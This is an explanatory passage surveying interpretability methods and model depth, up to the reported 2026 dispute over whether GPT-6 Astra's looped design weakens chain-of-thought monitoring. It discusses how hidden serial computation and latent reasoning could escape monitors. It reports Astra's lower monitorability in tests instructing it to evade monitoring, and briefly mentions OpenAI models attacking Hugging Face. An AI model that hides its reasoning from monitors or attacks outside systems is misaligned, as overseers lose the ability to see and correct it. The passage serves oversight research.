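Describing a circuit in terms of whole heads and MLPs can leave out much of the computation, since an MLP may contain thousands of neurons with different roles. *Circuit Tracing*, published in 2025 by researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, breaks the MLPs down further. It uses a replacement model in which more readable components, called cross-layer transcoders, imitate the MLPs. Each transcoder consists of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature can read from one layer and contribute to several later ones. For a given prompt, researchers draw an attribution graph that shows which features influenced each other and the output.

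A cross-layer transcoder can shorten an explanation of a deep model because, when several layers in a row strengthen the same feature, a graph of the model's computation can show that feature once instead of once per layer. Anthropic's researchers first developed the method on an 18-layer model and then applied it to a version of Claude. They found that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are among these successes.

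The figure of a quarter is hard to interpret as a measure of opacity because the researchers themselves judged what was satisfying, and there is no matching figure for a much smaller or shallower model. Anthropic cautions that, even for short and simple prompts, the method captures only a fraction of the computation, and that some of the mechanisms it shows may be artifacts of the tools. A replacement model can reach the same output as the original through different computations, so researchers need to change features in the original model and check the result.

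### Architecture against size

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that the design of a model's attention affects its circuits more than its size does. In standard attention, each head computes its own query, key and value for every token. The match between one token's query and other tokens' keys determines how much information the head copies from each token's value. In grouped-query attention, several heads share the same keys and values, which saves memory. The Pythia models use standard attention, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models use grouped-query attention.

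Venkatesh compared three models from each family, from 160 million to 7 billion parameters, on three tasks. The first was the indirect-object task. In the second, the model read random tokens that included A followed by B, and had to predict B when A appeared again. Heads that continue such repeated patterns are called induction heads. The third task used 493 facts, such as the capital of France. For each task, Venkatesh ablated heads in order of importance until the model had lost 80 per cent of its performance.

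| Model | Layers | Indirect objects | Induction | Facts that model knows | Facts its whole family knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The smallest Pythia model could not do the induction task, so its entry for that task is not evidence about a circuit. In every other comparison, Qwen2.5 needed fewer ablations. The difference was small for indirect objects and very large for facts.

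Size has no consistent effect in these figures. In Pythia, the number of ablations rises from 22 to 28 for induction but falls from 135 to 4 for the facts each model knows. For the facts that all three Pythia models know, it falls and then rises. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B have the same number of layers and identical results, although the 7B model has almost five times as many parameters. Depth does not explain the difference between the families either, since Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-0.5B both have 24 layers but need 22 and 2 ablations, respectively, for induction.

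The figures favour grouped-query attention less than they appear to, because each ablation removes more heads in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia. Removing a shared key and value in Qwen2.5 disables every head that uses them, six in the 1.5B model and seven in the other two. If each of the six ablations in Qwen2.5-1.5B's induction circuit disabled a different group, they removed 36 heads in total, more than the 22 in Pythia-1.4B. In that case, the induction results would not show a more concentrated circuit.

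The location of the Qwen2.5 ablations raises a more serious doubt. In the 1.5B and 7B models, the critical heads for both indirect objects and facts are in the first layer. Every later layer builds on what this layer adds to the residual stream, so damaging it may break far more than one circuit. If so, the ablations don't show that either task depends specifically on those heads.

In Venkatesh's controls, ablating a random head in a middle layer did not hurt performance on the indirect-object task, and ablating other layers did not harm factual recall in Qwen2.5-1.5B. These results show that the first layer matters more than the others, but not that its role is specific to these tasks. A better control would test whether the model can still predict ordinary text after the ablation, but Venkatesh does not report one.

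The direction of the errors also has more than one possible explanation. After one ablation, Qwen2.5-1.5B's logit difference for indirect objects went from 1.37 in favour of the right name to 1.03 in favour of the wrong one. The model could have lost the circuit that rules out the repeated name, but a badly damaged model might also favour that name because it occurs twice.

The doubt about the first layer does not apply to Qwen2.5-0.5B, because its critical heads for indirect objects are in the last layer and its most important head for facts is in layer 4. However, the paper's text gives the number of ablations this model needs for facts as eight, while its results table lists one. The paper also reports the same damage, 97.2 per cent, for ablating one shared key and value in the first layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B as for ablating the whole layer.

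Pythia's results for facts also need caution. Pythia-160M has 144 heads, and it lost 80 per cent of its accuracy only after 135 of them (94 per cent) were removed. This looks more like evidence that its answers depend little on attention than evidence of a circuit spread over 135 heads. Earlier research that Venkatesh cites located factual knowledge mainly in the MLPs, which this experiment did not alter.

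Besides attention, the two families differ in training data, tokenizers and training methods, and Venkatesh used different prompt formats for the facts. Venkatesh accepts that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would take matched models trained with and without it. The results come from a single author and have not yet been replicated. They are good evidence that size alone does not predict how many ablations break a task, but much weaker evidence that grouped-query attention is the reason.

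Even if one attention head were a real bottleneck, so that a task failed without it, researchers would know where to look but would still have to explain what the head does.

### The cost of finding features

Sparse autoencoders address a different part of the problem, the mixing of several features in one neuron. An autoencoder is a small network that takes in a vector and tries to output the same vector. A sparse autoencoder does this by way of a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. For an activation vector x, it computes

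f = max(0, Ax + b) and x̂ = Df + c,

where f is the list of features and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts A, b, D and c to reduce

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction. The second penalizes activity, so the autoencoder has to reconstruct each activation from few features. The number λ sets the balance between the two. If a layer stores six features in four neurons, an autoencoder with six or more entries in f can, in principle, give each feature its own entry. Researchers then look at the texts that activate an entry to work out what it represents.

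The number of weights in the autoencoders depends on both the width and the depth of the model. Suppose the list f is 32 times as long as x. For GPT-2's smallest version, with vectors of length 768, A and D together have about 38 million weights. For GPT-2 XL, with vectors of length 1,600, they have about 164 million. Autoencoders for every layer would have about 450 million weights in total for the 12 layers of the small model and 7.9 billion for the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL, which is five times as many as GPT-2 XL itself. Between the small model and GPT-2 XL, the increase in depth multiplies the total by 4, and the increase in width multiplies it by 4.3.

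A fixed multiple of 32 may also be too small for a larger model. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) that, with the number of active features held constant, larger language models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same reconstruction error. Their largest autoencoder had 16 million features and was trained on activations from GPT-4. Replacing those activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions made GPT-4's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power, so the features missed much of what GPT-4 had learned.

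Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar gap in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). They trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on one middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Many features were easy to recognise, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to its name in several languages and to pictures of it. The reconstructions left up to 35 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active on a large sample of text, compared with about 2 per cent in one with a million features.

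The unexplained third makes it hard to rule out a rare but dangerous behaviour, which might depend on the part that the autoencoder misses. The features it finds also may not be the model's own units. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists duplicated features, features that split into narrower ones, and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start.

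This is the clearest evidence so far that larger models are harder to explain, but it concerns only the effort one method requires and how much it leaves out. It does not show that the concepts themselves become less clear, and the results across model sizes do not separate the effects of depth and width.

### Training models to have smaller circuits

Researchers can also train a model to be easier to interpret, instead of looking for interpretable features afterwards. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao and other researchers at OpenAI forced most of their models' weights to be exactly zero, so that each unit connected to only a few others and was less able to mix unrelated features.

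Researchers tested small models on simple programming tasks, such as closing quoted text with the type of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could while keeping a set level of performance. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Some were simple enough for them to describe from beginning to end.

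In a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the model less capable. A larger model had smaller circuits at the same capability, or more capability with circuits of the same size. Increasing model size therefore helped as long as the number of connections stayed low, which fits the argument from superposition.

The largest of these models are tiny by current standards. The researchers had difficulty keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and sparse models need far more computing power than ordinary models of the same capability. Still, the experiments show that two models can do the same task equally well but differ greatly in how much there is to explain.

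### Whether larger models could be easier to explain

Olah conjectured that, over part of the capability range, more capable models might be easier to interpret because their concepts are clearer. Huh and colleagues offer a possible reason in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They argue that models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, because the same reality lies behind all their data.

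One study compared pairs of models by giving both models the same items and checking whether each item had the same nearest neighbours in both representations. For example, two models agree on a photograph of a beach if both place it near photographs of boats. Vision models that performed well on more tasks agreed more with each other. In tests where language models received captions and vision models received the matching pictures, language models that predicted text better also agreed more with the vision models.

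If representations converge, an explanation of one large model would help explain the next. The indirect-object circuit, which recurs across the Pythia models, is a small example. But the agreement between language and vision models reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. Models could also converge on concepts that people do not share, which would make them more alike but no easier to understand.

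Another reason for optimism is that the tools may improve along with the models. Tigges and colleagues could search for circuits with the same number of runs whatever the model's size, while older methods needed more runs for larger models. Bills and colleagues found that stronger language models wrote better explanations of neurons. Barez and colleagues survey newer methods that go beyond single neurons, including some that train a language model to answer questions in ordinary language about another network's activations.

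Such methods could produce short explanations of models with any number of layers, but a fluent explanation may be wrong. The model that writes it could guess from the topic of the text instead of using the activations, and a stronger model could guess better. The explanations therefore need a causal test like the one Huang and colleagues applied to GPT-2 XL. They found that changing even the neurons with the most confident explanations had little or no effect on the output.

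## How deep deployed models have become and how much they compute between readable steps

If depth makes models harder to explain, the problem should get worse as developers build deeper models. Language models have grown enormously since 2020, but mostly in ways other than depth. Some newer designs may matter more, because they let a model do far more computation between one readable token and the next, even without extra weights.

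### Layer counts since 2020

Developers who release a model's weights also publish its number of layers. The table lists some well-known open models, along with GPT-3, whose design OpenAI described though it never released the weights. The last column gives the number of parameters each model uses per token.

| Year | Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | Used per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
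| 2020 | GPT-3 | 96 | 12,288 | 175 billion | 175 billion |
| 2021 | GPT-J | 28 | 4,096 | 6 billion | 6 billion |
| 2022 | OPT-175B | 96 | 12,288 | 175 billion | 175 billion |
| 2022 | BLOOM | 70 | 14,336 | 176 billion | 176 billion |
| 2023 | Llama 2 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 70 billion | 70 billion |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,384 | 405 billion | 405 billion |
| 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 61 | 7,168 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
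| 2025 | Qwen3-235B | 94 | 4,096 | 235 billion | 22 billion |
| 2025 | Kimi K2 | 61 | 7,168 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |

The deepest model in the table has only 30 more layers than GPT-3. Kimi K2 has almost six times as many parameters as GPT-3 but 35 fewer layers. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro 61 layers, the same number as DeepSeek-V3. The paper also uses a more careful measure of depth than the number of layers. By that measure too, open models have barely become deeper in recent years, except for the very recent Kimi-K3.

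OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the layer counts of their strongest models, so the table can't show whether those models follow the same pattern.

### Width and experts

Most of a standard transformer's weights are in its layers. A layer of width d has about 12d² weights, with 4d² in attention and 8d² in the feedforward network that processes each token. GPT-3 has 96 layers of width 12,288, which gives about 174 billion weights. Because the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of layers but with the square of the width, a developer can make a model much larger without making it much deeper.

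A mixture of experts can add even more parameters without adding layers. It replaces the small network in a layer with many alternatives, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K2 has 384 experts in nearly every layer, and its router picks eight. The experts run in parallel, so adding more does not lengthen the path from input to output.

Sheffield and colleagues compared the depth of open models with their number of active parameters, the ones used for each token. Depth grew roughly as the number of active parameters to the power 0.26. At that rate, a model needs about 14 times as many active parameters to be twice as deep. If the number of active parameters is proportional to depth times width squared, as in a standard transformer, a model with ten times as many would be about 1.8 times as deep and 2.3 times as wide.

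They also projected how fast depth would grow over time, which takes three assumptions:

1. The computing power used to train leading models keeps growing fivefold each year, as the research organisation Epoch AI estimates it has.
2. Active parameters grow in proportion to the square root of that computing power. This follows from a rule that DeepMind derived when it developed Chinchilla, which recommends increasing a model's size and its training data at the same rate.
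3. Depth keeps growing as roughly the fourth root of active parameters.

Depth would then grow as the eighth root of computing power, by a factor of 5^(1/8), or about 1.22, each year, and double every three to four years. This is a projection, and recent open models have grown more slowly. Many developers also train on more data than DeepMind's rule recommends, which keeps models smaller and would slow the growth in depth further. But Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that the best way to enlarge future models will involve increasing depth somewhat faster.

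### Links between layers and how much each layer does

A model may also do less computation in sequence than its layer count suggests. Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a signal can pass through a layer or go around it. Three layers give eight possible routes, only one of which uses all three. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied a 110-layer image network and found that most of the gradient, the signal used to adjust the weights during training, came through routes only 10 to 34 layers long.

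In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Gromov and colleagues tested how many layers language models need. They removed the run of consecutive layers that least changed the vectors passing through it, then briefly retrained the remaining layers to compensate for the removal. Llama 2 models kept most of their accuracy on question-answering tests until about half of their layers were gone, while Qwen models could lose only about a fifth. The least important layers were mostly deep ones, though the very last layers were important.

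These tests mostly measure knowledge, so a model might pass them with half its layers and still need the others for longer reasoning. As Gromov and colleagues removed more layers, the models also became gradually worse at predicting ordinary text, so the removed layers contributed something that the questions didn't require.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), Csordás, Manning and Potts studied models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 families. Layers in the second half of a model added much less to the residual stream than layers in the first half, and skipping these later layers had a much smaller effect on subsequent computation.

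Csordás and colleagues found no evidence that models use more layers for questions that combine more facts, as would be expected if deeper models used their depth to build longer chains of reasoning. They then trained linear maps to predict a deeper model's vectors from a shallower model's. Layers at the same relative position matched best, so a layer halfway through the shallow model corresponded to one halfway through the deep model. The deeper model seems to spread similar work over more layers, making smaller adjustments in each.

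Later layers scored worse in the ratings of GPT-2 XL's neurons, either because more layers came before them or because they were close to the output. If layers match by relative position, the second explanation becomes more likely, and adding layers need not lower the average score. Such a match also suggests that the number of layers overstates how much harder a deeper model is to explain, although a person still has to work out how the smaller adjustments add up.

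Some newer models link their layers in more elaborate ways than a single residual stream. DeepSeek-V4-Pro carries several parallel streams through the network, and each layer computes how to mix them. However, the direction of the links matters more than their number. If every link runs from an earlier layer to a later one, the number of layers limits how many steps the model can compute in sequence before it writes a token. A link from a late layer back to an early one removes that limit.

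### Opaque serial depth

In *serial* computation, each step depends on the result of the one before. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind propose a way to measure how much of it a model can do without writing anything down, in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break a network down into simple operations and mark the points where people can read the content, such as the tokens of a chain of thought. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between such points, in the shallowest reasonably sized circuit of such operations that computes the same function.

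Finding the shallowest circuit that computes a function is usually intractable. But any circuit that computes it gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, and the network itself is such a circuit. To get this bound, we mostly need to count the steps each part of the network takes. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step, so multiplying each of a thousand numbers by its own weight takes one step. Adding the products takes more, because each operation adds only two numbers. Four numbers take two steps, one to add both pairs and one to add the two sums. In general, adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, so a thousand numbers take ten.

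Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a small example with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units and one output:

- The first hidden layer takes 2 steps, one to multiply the input by a weight and one to apply ReLU.
- The second takes 4 steps, one to multiply, two to add four products, and one to apply ReLU.
- The output takes 3 steps, one to multiply and two to add.

The total is 9. A third hidden layer of four units would raise it to 13. Doubling the width of both hidden layers would raise it only to 11, because each of the two sums takes one more step.

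In a language model, the longest path runs through all the layers once. A chain of thought of 10,000 tokens does not make it longer, because a readable token separates each run of the network from the next. The table below gives upper bounds on the path's length for Google's Gemma 3 models, each processing the longest text it can. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out these bounds by hand, with the help of a language model, and also wrote a program that computes looser bounds in seconds.

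| Model | Layers | Width | Bound by hand | Bound by program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 1,152 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 2,560 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 3,840 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 5,376 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. Most of that increase comes from having 2.4 times as many layers.

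The program also gave a bound of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters, much lower than the 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that mixtures of experts probably reduce depth. But the mixture-of-experts model has 28 layers and Gemma has 48, and their layers differ in design. The program also assumed texts of 512 tokens for the first model and about 128,000 for Gemma, although the formula worked out by hand implies that shortening Gemma's text to 512 tokens lowers its bound by only 128. The comparison therefore shows that experts let a developer put as many active parameters into fewer layers, but not that they shorten the path through a layer.

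### What doubling the width does

Sheffield and colleagues developed their own version of the measure. For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a text of S tokens, their estimate is

L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with each logarithm rounded up. Every layer has four sums over roughly as many numbers as the model is wide, which gives the first term. Attention adds up contributions from all the tokens, which gives the second. The 17 covers operations whose length barely changes with the model's size.

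For a model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 2^20 tokens (about a million), the two logarithms are 12 and 20. The table shows the effect of doubling one of these numbers.

| Model | Calculation | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 × (48 + 20 + 17) | 5,100 |
| Twice the text | 60 × (48 + 21 + 17) | 5,160 |
| Twice the width | 60 × (52 + 20 + 17) | 5,340 |
| Twice the layers | 120 × (48 + 20 + 17) | 10,200 |

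Doubling a model's width makes each layer about four times as large but increases the depth by less than 5 per cent. Doubling the number of layers doubles both the model's size and its depth. A wide model can therefore do far more computation than a narrow one before it produces a token, but hardly any more steps in sequence.

### Why two papers give different numbers for one model

Sheffield and colleagues give an upper bound of 1,954 steps for Gemma 3 1B, less than half the upper bound of 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues give for the same network. The numbers differ mainly because the two groups define a step differently.

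Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a step as one elementary operation, such as adding two numbers or applying ReLU to one. Sheffield and colleagues let a step compute any function of two 32-bit values, so one step can multiply two activations by their weights, add the products and apply ReLU. Gemma's activations are 16-bit numbers, so two fit into one 32-bit value, which can save another step in a long sum.

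Normalization makes the biggest difference. A transformer repeatedly rescales its vectors to a standard size, which requires summing the squares of each vector's entries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count 17 steps for each of four such operations in a layer of Gemma 3 1B, or 68 of the 169 steps in most of its layers. Sheffield and colleagues let this sum run in parallel with the next multiplication and apply the scale afterwards, so it adds only a few steps. With all these reductions, most layers take 73 steps.

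A depth of 5,000 by one method therefore can't be compared with a depth of 5,000 by the other. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies that keep their model designs secret report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, calculating both the same way.

### Where the measure misleads

The longest path may consist of trivial steps. To mix its parallel streams, DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses tables of 16 numbers in which each row and each column must add up to one. It rescales the rows, then the columns, and repeats this many times because each rescaling changes the sums the previous one corrected. Each round depends on the result of the last. Sheffield and colleagues count 100 steps for each of these operations. With two operations per layer and 61 layers, that makes 12,200 steps, the largest part of the model's depth.

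These operations involve very few numbers and no learned weights, so almost no hidden reasoning could happen in them. Sheffield and colleagues call the result a flaw in their definition. Leaving these operations out shortens the longest path by 25 per cent.

Kimi-K3 is a less clear case because part of its attention uses a running summary that it updates from token to token. A circuit can combine these updates in parallel, even though they look sequential, so they make the model only moderately deeper. Sheffield and colleagues think some of this extra depth is real, but it is probably less of a concern than the same depth from stacking more layers.

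The measure also depends on what counts as readable. In one experimental method, the model feeds a weighted blend of several possible next tokens back into itself instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still count the blend as readable because it consists of ordinary tokens, but Sheffield and colleagues would not, because the model's training to predict text included no such blends. If the model takes 1,000 such steps, its depth is 1,000 times as high under Sheffield and colleagues' definition.

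Sheffield and colleagues count a chain of thought as readable if it began as natural language and later training only changed how the model uses it, even if the text ends up garbled. They chose this rule so that a developer could calculate the depth between readable steps before training a model. Under this rule, a low depth does not guarantee a clear chain of thought.

Both versions measure only how much serial computation a design permits. Findings by Csordás and colleagues suggest that models may use much less.

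### Looped transformers

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers more than once before it outputs a token. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model released in July 2026, is one example. According to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, it has 22 layers and runs through all of them twice. It therefore has an effective depth of 44 layers but stores the weights of only 22.

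Looping saves little besides memory for weights. The second pass takes as much computation as 22 new layers would and needs its own stored attention data. The model's developers tried more than two passes, but the gains were too small to justify slower and less stable training.

Other models loop more. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 layers four times, for an effective depth of 192, twice that of GPT-3, which has 67 times as many parameters. A 2025 research model described in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* has two layers at the start, four in a loop and two at the end. The person running it chooses the number of passes through the loop, and its effective depth is 36 with 8 passes and 260 with 64. Raschka reports that more than about eight passes hardly helped it complete everyday descriptions sensibly, but its mathematics and programming continued to improve.

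Looping lets a model's depth increase without a matching increase in its size. Growing by a factor of 1.22 a year, depth would take more than three years to double, but running every layer twice doubles it at once. The extra computation still limits depth, because each additional pass takes time for every token.

A looped model can be as deep as an ordinary one with far fewer weights to study. The tent network, the simplest example, repeats a single operation and is easy to explain at any depth. But a transformer's layer can do different things on each pass because its input vectors change. Researchers would have to check whether an explanation of the first pass also holds for the second.

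The looped models described so far write a readable token after their last pass. One variant changes this by letting different passes share their stored attention data. In an ordinary transformer, a layer can look only at what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens. With shared data, the first pass on a new token may be able to read the results of the last pass on the previous token. A path of computation can then run through every pass on one token and continue through every pass on the next, so the variant's depth grows in proportion to the length of the text, as Sheffield and colleagues note. When Nanbeige's developers tried sharing the data to save memory, the model performed worse, so they released the version that keeps each pass's data separate.

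### Latent reasoning

Latent reasoning goes further by replacing some written steps. In COCONUT, a method Meta researchers published in 2024, a model feeds its last vector straight back into its first layer instead of turning it into a token, and repeats this for several steps before it writes anything. For the 60-layer model above, 1,000 such steps would give a depth of 5.1 million. According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 by the same measure.

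Brown-Cohen and colleagues are less certain that such vectors are always unreadable. People may be able to translate them if training keeps them close to the vectors for ordinary tokens, but they are probably not readable if training only rewards vectors that help solve hard problems. The tools for reading activations might help, but they would have to replace the chain of thought as a record of the model's reasoning.

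A model can also pass both a token and a vector from one step to the next. The full-bandwidth transformer, described in an August 2026 paper, writes a token at every step and combines it with its last vector before the next run. The text looks like an ordinary chain of thought, but the vector also carries information that people can't read. The model's depth grows with the number of tokens, as in COCONUT.

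Raschka reports that the method shortened the written reasoning of a one-billion-parameter model on a mathematics test without lowering its accuracy. The effect disappeared after the model was trained to follow instructions. The study did not compare the method with adding layers, so it does not show that the second channel specifically caused the shortening.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

These designs received wide attention in September 2026. On 1 September, the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, another name for looping, in its new model GPT-6 Astra, and that the technique obscured some or all of the model's reasoning. The report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development, according to *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026).

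Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He said OpenAI cares deeply about monitoring chains of thought. He called the technique fragile and said it was getting less reliable, for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture.

In his statement, Pachocki neither confirms nor denies looping. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses some form of it, but notes that OpenAI has not officially confirmed this and that Astra could instead have more ordinary layers. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, treats looping as fact. He writes that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

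Several of the critics had worked on AI safety for years. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of Redwood's paper on opaque serial depth, said the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was correct, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the use of recurrent depth potentially reckless. He pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to reconstruct how OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July.

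Kahn reports that several experts were less alarmed by Astra's own reasoning than by the precedent, which other companies might follow and extend. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and asked him to lead work on an industry standard.

Others thought the report had misunderstood the technique. Raschka argued that reusing layers does not in itself suppress a chain of thought, because it adds hidden computation before each token just as ordinary layers do. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains the same point with a four-layer model that runs its two middle layers three times. The signal passes through eight layers, so monitoring the model is like monitoring one built with eight layers. Looped models such as Ouro-Thinking also write out their reasoning, contrary to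 Kahn's article, which says that a looped model's only output in ordinary language is its final answer. That description would fit a model that does all its reasoning in vectors.

If Pachocki's figure counts all the computation between readable tokens, it would rule out the enormous depths of latent reasoning. It is less informative about smaller changes in depth, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth. GPT-4 may also be the wrong comparison. Sheffield and colleagues consider it plausible that the models just before Astra were as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. In that case, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors and still fit Pachocki's figure.

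### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI found in its own tests that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model. Monitorability here means how well someone reading the written reasoning can detect particular facts about what the model is doing. OpenAI's technical report on Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" and lower monitorability at most output lengths.

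The decrease appeared mainly in tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, so the results show what Astra can do when asked and are much weaker evidence about its ordinary behaviour. OpenAI says Astra breaks security and safety rules less readily than GPT-5.6 Sol across its alignment tests as a whole, but that the company takes the trend seriously.

In its announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI attributes the decrease to Astra having more control over what it writes on simpler tasks and being able to solve problems with fewer written steps. Astra still seems to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks require. OpenAI's explanation does not mention looping.

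The second reason could still involve depth, because a deeper model can compute more between tokens. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. Raschka thinks capability is the more likely explanation, since a better model makes fewer mistakes and has less to correct. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna, which is smaller than GPT-5.6 Sol, uses 80 per cent more tokens to reach similar results, and he argues that nobody concludes from this that Sol is much harder to interpret.

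Training can remove a model's written steps without adding layers. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) trained GPT-2 small to multiply with all its working written out, then removed the steps from the training examples a few at a time. The model eventually multiplied two nine-digit numbers with up to 99 per cent accuracy and no written working. With standard training, GPT-2 small could not get beyond four digits.

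Shorter reasoning therefore does not prove that a model has become deeper. The cause of Astra's lower monitorability cannot be established without comparing two versions of the model that differ only in depth, or at least having a full description of its design.

### Tasks solved without written reasoning

*Think Fast* (2026), by Gould and colleagues, directly measures what models can do without a chain of thought. The researchers collected varied tasks, including mathematics, puzzles and programming, and estimated how long each would take a person. They had the models answer immediately, in most of the tests with a single token. They then fitted a curve showing how success falls as tasks get longer, and found the length at which a model succeeds half the time.

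For GPT-5.5, that length was about three minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from under one minute to about an hour. The interval is wide partly because the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. Looking up a fact may take a person several minutes and a model a single step, while a small number puzzle that takes a person a minute may take a model many steps in sequence.

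Without written reasoning, Astra solves 77 per cent of the competition mathematics problems, compared with 39 per cent for GPT-5.5. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out the rule behind coloured grids, Astra scores 55 per cent and GPT-5.5 scores 1 per cent. The gain on Sudoku is much smaller, from 25 to 31 per cent. These uneven gains make it hard to sum up the model's ability in one number.

Astra also gets at least 98 per cent right on ten of the 37 sets of tasks, so those sets are too easy to show its limit. Fitting the usual curve to the tasks with single-token answers gives a length of 2.5 hours, but leaving out those sets gives about nine minutes. The increase over GPT-5.5 is probably real, but its size is unknown.

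These scores also do not measure depth. Adding meaningless text to a question, such as the numbers from 1 to 500, raises Astra's score on the mathematics problems by about 12 percentage points. The extra tokens let the model compute more in parallel, while the longest path through its layers stays almost the same length. A model can therefore solve more problems without written reasoning because it does more in parallel, or because it learned a shorter method in training, as happened with multiplication.

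Experiments that loop a model's layers come closer to isolating the effect of depth, because they can add passes without adding weights. According to Raschka, *Beyond Parameters*, a 2025 study, did this in small models and tested memory and reasoning separately. Repeating layers barely changed how much information a model could memorize, but it improved performance on multi-step math problems.
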